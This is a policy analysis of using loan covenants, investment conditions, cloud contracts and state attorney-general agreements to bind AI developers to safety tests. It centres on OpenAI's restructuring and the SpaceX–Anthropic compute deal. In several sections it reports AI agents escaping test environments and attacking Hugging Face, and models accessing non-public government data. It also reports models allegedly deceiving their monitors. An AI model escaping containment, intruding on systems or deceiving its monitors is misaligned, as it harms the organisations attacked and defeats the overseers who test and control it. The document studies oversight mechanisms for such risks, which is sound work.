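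But a legal opinion doesn't give anyone the right to enforce it. The Court's own advice isn't binding, only governments can bring cases there, and the fishermen who sued the IFC found out how hard it is to take a development bank to a national court. The scholars also wrote their opinion for a campaign group, and the banks' lawyers may disagree with it.

None of the banks' replies that GlobalCapital reported accepted the duty. The World Bank Group had already told Bank Climate Advocates in October 2025 that the Court's advice would be "an important reference point", but that it didn't intend to debate its legal obligations in public. According to Weiner, the Asian Development Bank refused Bank Climate Advocates' requests for a meeting, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development promised one, then stopped answering.

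The opinion may have more effect on the governments that own the banks. A government that accepted it could tell its executive director to vote against a gas plant, much as the Pelosi Amendment bars the American director from voting for a project without an environmental assessment. Weiner said that many of the directors he met at the Asian Development Bank were concerned and had decided to ask their governments for legal guidance. But Karabo Mokgonyana of Power Shift Africa, a group in the same campaign, said that since Trump's return even directors from sympathetic governments had admitted to compromising on climate. They can keep doing so until a court or legislature makes the duty binding on them.

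## Loan and compute conditions on the safety of AI models

State officials have obtained binding promises about the safety of AI models at least once, even though the danger from a model isn't tied to one place. They did so in October 2025, when OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to a change in its corporate structure, and up to $20 billion of its funding depended on completing that change in time. Banks and compute providers have played a much smaller part, at least in public.

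### What lenders and investors have asked for

Most loan agreements and cloud contracts with AI developers are private, so outsiders can't tell how many contain a term about testing models. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025), an article published by the law firm Sidley, describes covenants for AI companies as tests of financial health. It recommends adapting them to borrowers whose revenue is volatile and whose assets are hard to value. A lender could follow that advice without asking whether the borrower tests its models for danger. The Equator Principles' data-centre guidance leaves each bank to decide how to consider the purpose of the computing.

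Some shareholders have published broader expectations. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said in 2023 that it expected boards to take responsibility for their companies' use of AI and to manage the risks. In February 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting backed a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI. Managers may pay attention to a vote that large, but neither the fund's statement nor the vote made any funding conditional on a safety test.

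Campaigners worried about AI developers have mostly addressed governments. One coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, represents more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reports that the coalition asked the US securities regulator, the SEC, to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before it sells shares to the public. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, want the SEC to pause the sale or set conditions on it until OpenAI discloses those risks. That would put real money at stake, though OpenAI could comply by describing a danger without reducing it.

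*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls on AI's funders, as well as its developers, regulators and users, to state publicly who can stop a dangerous system. The paper recommends starting with these public statements, then adding a contract that lets an outsider stop the work, and then a law. For now it asks only for the statements, because a company can publish one on its own without slowing down.

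### A landlord who may be able to take back the chips

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, agreed to rent computing at its Colossus data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as saying that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure their model, Claude, was good for humanity, and had been impressed. Musk added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

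If the contract gives SpaceX that right, it is a binding condition on the safety of a model. But Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release didn't mention the right and that it's unclear whether the contract does.

It would also be a poor condition. "Harm humanity" is vaguer than "limit noise", and Willison assumes Musk would decide what it meant. SpaceX would be judging a rival, because it develops Grok, which competes with Claude. Nothing in Musk's posts suggests that campaigners asked for the condition or that anyone outside SpaceX could invoke it.

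SpaceX may be able to leave its compute deal with Anthropic without a safety clause. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Either way, SpaceX could threaten to leave over safety, price or its own need for chips, and Anthropic might not know the real reason.

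### OpenAI's $20 billion deadline

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In 2024 it planned to restructure so that the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank also wanted OpenAI to restructure. In March 2025 it agreed to arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI, some of it from other investors. The first $10 billion was due in April. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a "recapitalization" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026, but only $10 billion otherwise. The recapitalization would replace OpenAI's unusual profit-sharing rules with ordinary shares.

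SoftBank's condition worked like a condition precedent in a loan, and it shows that a funder can make funding for a leading AI developer depend on how the developer is organised. SoftBank used the condition to get a company that was easier to invest in. The attorneys general could use the deadline for a different purpose, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if they held up the deal.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, already had the legal authority to supervise it as a nonprofit. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The sceptic argues that a campaign needs somebody entitled to speak for the people at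 risk. Delaware's attorney general had that role here, but only because OpenAI had chosen to be a charity.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked him to halt OpenAI's restructuring, account for the full value of the charity's assets and move them to an independent nonprofit. The coalition modelled its request on the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in California, which had created new foundations with the old charities' money.

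About two weeks later a second group, including former OpenAI employees, published an open letter to both attorneys general. According to Fortune, the petition had focused on getting a fair price for the charity, while the letter's signatories were more worried that a company with a duty to its shareholders would control a very powerful technology.

In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all and that the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. The attorneys general negotiated until late October, when both agreed not to object to the new plan. On 26 December SoftBank completed the second payment by investing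 $22.5 billion of its own, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made its promises to California in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a model's release.

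| What OpenAI agreed | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can halt a release | Taking away the power, though the memorandum also provides for notice of changes to it |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Weighing shareholders' profits, which outsiders could rarely prove |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Appointing the chair to that board |
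| Within a year, one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Missing the deadline |
| Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | Refusing to meet |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control | Agreeing without notice |

The promises are stronger than a pledge because the San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. The attorney general's office can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the changes that require notice.

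The easiest promises to check are about meetings and board seats. The memorandum lets a committee stop a dangerous model but doesn't specify when the committee must do so. It sets no test that a model has to pass and no fixed penalty for a breach. The committee could approve every model OpenAI builds without necessarily breaking the agreement. The nonprofit's control also lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

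Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its control. Weissman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to LAist.

### How much the campaigners changed

EyesOnOpenAI describes itself as one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. The coalition had been pressing officials since at least the autumn of 2024, so it may have influenced the investigation, but the petition can't have started it. When the deal closed, Bonta said that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s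 Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which would put the start in about April 2024, a year before the petition. Jennings also began her review before the petition, starting it six months earlier in response to news of OpenAI's plan.

The petitioners also didn't get the main thing they wanted. The charity's assets stayed within OpenAI's structure, with a foundation that owned roughly 26% of the company. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed the charity had received a fair price. The signatories of the open letter did better, since the nonprofit kept control and the officials obtained safety promises.

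Without the campaigns, the attorneys general would probably still have reviewed the deal, because they supervise charities and the deal was enormous. But they might have settled for a good price and asked for less on safety. More than 50 local organisations also made it harder for Bonta, an elected official, to approve the first plan quietly. Musk was suing over OpenAI's structure at the same time, which gave the company another reason to compromise. The campaigners seem to have strengthened conditions that the officials would have sought in some form anyway, and the SoftBank deadline made OpenAI more willing to accept them.

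### The first year

The officials lost much of this leverage once the deal closed and SoftBank paid. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the agreement before OpenAI's planned share sale. Its *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) requested an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. The coalition chose a good moment, since a company about to sell shares has strong reason to avoid a dispute with a regulator.

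OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second nonprofit-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, apparently by the same coalition, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

The report card goes further than the memorandum in one respect, because it says that the nonprofit must properly staff and fund its safety committee. The memorandum only requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably requests, so if the committee asks for too little, it may lack resources without anyone breaking a promise.

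In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on the allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

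The lawsuit makes two claims, under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta could have brought both without the memorandum, but some of its promises could still matter in the dispute. OpenAI had agreed to give his office timely information about its operations, and his office now complains that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

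The attack also showed that the memorandum's best-known safeguard, the power to halt a release, does not help when a model escapes before release. But the safety committee also oversees OpenAI's practices during model development, so in principle it could have demanded a more secure test environment.

### Whether the incidents supply a claimant

Hugging Face is not the only identifiable victim of model harm. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those reports may involve organisations that could show a loss, although they aren't 80 confirmed attacks.

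If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company can claim its repair costs from the developer. It would have a much harder time suing the bank that financed the developer's data centre, which may not have known about the test. Victims may prefer to settle quietly, especially if they do business with the developer, and they can't speak for those a more capable model might harm later.

Public nuisance law comes closer to solving that problem. It covers conduct that affects a considerable number of people, and the attorney general can sue on their behalf. California is asking the court to weigh the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users against the social value of the testing. Residents generally can't bring such a claim unless they have suffered some special injury, so campaigners can give Bonta evidence, which his office has asked for, but they depend on him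 to act.

The fines may not be large. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and reach a much higher figure. But OpenAI had 50,000 times as much at stake under SoftBank's deadline. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from any misconduct, and either order could matter more than the fines.

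### A covenant for a loan to an AI developer

Suppose a group of banks agrees to lend an AI developer $10 billion in five equal payments. Campaigners could ask them to include terms like these, which are only an illustration:

- Before the borrower releases a new model, or tests one with its safeguards switched off, an outside evaluator approved by the lenders examines the model and the environment that contains it. The lenders receive the results.
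- The borrower reports any sign that a model has entered another organisation's systems, or escaped its test environment, within 72 hours of first detecting it.
- After a serious breach, the lenders make no further payment until the evaluator confirms in writing that the borrower has fixed the cause. Skipping an evaluation, hiding an incident and releasing a model that failed its evaluation all count as serious.

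The Hugging Face attack shows why the covenant's wording matters. A duty to evaluate models only before release would have missed it, and a duty to report incidents that the developer has "confirmed" might have too. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel, write that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Under the illustrative covenant, the first signs of an escape in May could have started the 72-hour period well before the attack. But the lenders would also receive many reports about events that turned out to be harmless.

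Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The lenders could test theirs once a year by rehearsing a suspension without withholding money, so that the agent bank knows whom to call and the evaluator knows what to check.

### Four objections

Banks know little about AI models, but they could hire outside evaluators, just as they hire consultants to assess turbine exhaust. Such evaluators already exist, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving some of them permanent access. An evaluator can tell a bank whether a test took place and whether the test environment was properly isolated, but establishing that a model is safe is much harder. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems monitoring them, and a model that deceives a monitor might also deceive an evaluator.

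Outside evaluation also carries risks. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had reached the internet from an outside company's evaluation environment and broken into real organisations' systems. The loan covenant would therefore have to cover the evaluator's security as well as the borrower's.

The covenant is much better suited to a loan made directly to a developer than to one like the loan behind the Texas campus, because the borrower there is a landlord that can't make promises about OpenAI's models. Equity investors such as SoftBank also deal directly with the developer, and a guarantor could ask for similar terms in return for its guarantee.

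Enforcing the covenant could make AI less safe if the lenders called a default and seized a developer's chips, because they would probably sell them to the highest bidder, who might care less about safety. The lenders could agree in advance to sell the chips only to a buyer that accepts the same covenant, though this might lower the price. The illustration avoids seizure by relying on suspending loan payments to the developer, but this no longer works once the developer has received the last payment. The lenders could then raise the interest rate until the developer fixed the problem, which would keep some pressure on it without transferring the chips.

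The developer might also simply borrow elsewhere. Suppose the lenders withhold one $2 billion payment for 60 days, and the developer replaces it with a loan that costs two percentage points more. The extra interest is:

$2 billion × 0.02 × 60/365 ≈ $6.6 million

A large developer would barely notice that. If it couldn't find another lender, it might miss payments to its suppliers, which would be far more serious. The covenant therefore works best when the borrower has few alternatives or when most lenders ask for the same thing. Even then, a competitor that doesn't need to borrow could build a similar model without the tests.

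Lenders now have a financial argument for such a covenant. A developer whose models attack other companies may face lawsuits, lose customers and have to stop training. A bank that asks for tests to protect its loan should also have less to fear from the 2025 order on "debanking" than one that objects to AI on principle.

### The same terms in a cloud contract

A compute provider contracts directly with the developer, so the problem of the landlord mostly disappears. It can also cut off the service at any time, whereas a bank that has paid out a loan has to ask for its money back. The largest providers employ people who understand AI models. But several of them develop competing models or own part of the developer, so an independent evaluator should decide whether a breach has occurred.

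The contract would need a more precise trigger than Musk's "harm humanity". It could let the provider suspend training and high-risk tests if a developer failed to report that a model had escaped, while leaving finished models running for the businesses and hospitals that use them. Providers can probably distinguish training from running a finished model without reading the customer's data. The developer should see the evidence and get a quick appeal before a suspension starts, unless waiting would be dangerous.

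Developers and providers could still turn to other partners. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A developer with agreements on that scale can move some work to another provider if one suspends service, though perhaps not its largest training run. The provider that suspended service would have idle chips and might rent them to a less careful developer. A developer about to spend billions can also refuse the clause, much as Israel reportedly refused Google's and Amazon's usual terms.

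### How a state safety law could enter a loan

Banks could avoid negotiating many of these terms if a state made them law, since loan agreements commonly require the borrower to obey it.

California's SB 53, as originally passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A bank lending to OpenAI wouldn't automatically receive the incident reports, so the loan agreement should require the borrower to send copies.

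A law requiring independent audits would help lenders more, because they would not have to choose a standard and the developer would already be paying the auditor. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. If California required these audits, a bank could make each payment depend on the latest audit report.

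If Bonta wins an injunction on how OpenAI tests its models, a loan agreement in which OpenAI promises to obey court orders could make complying with that injunction a condition of the loan.

State AI safety laws may not last. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking such legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If a court struck down an audit law, a borrower that had promised only to obey the law would no longer owe its lenders an audit. A bank can guard against this by making the audit a separate promise in the loan agreement.
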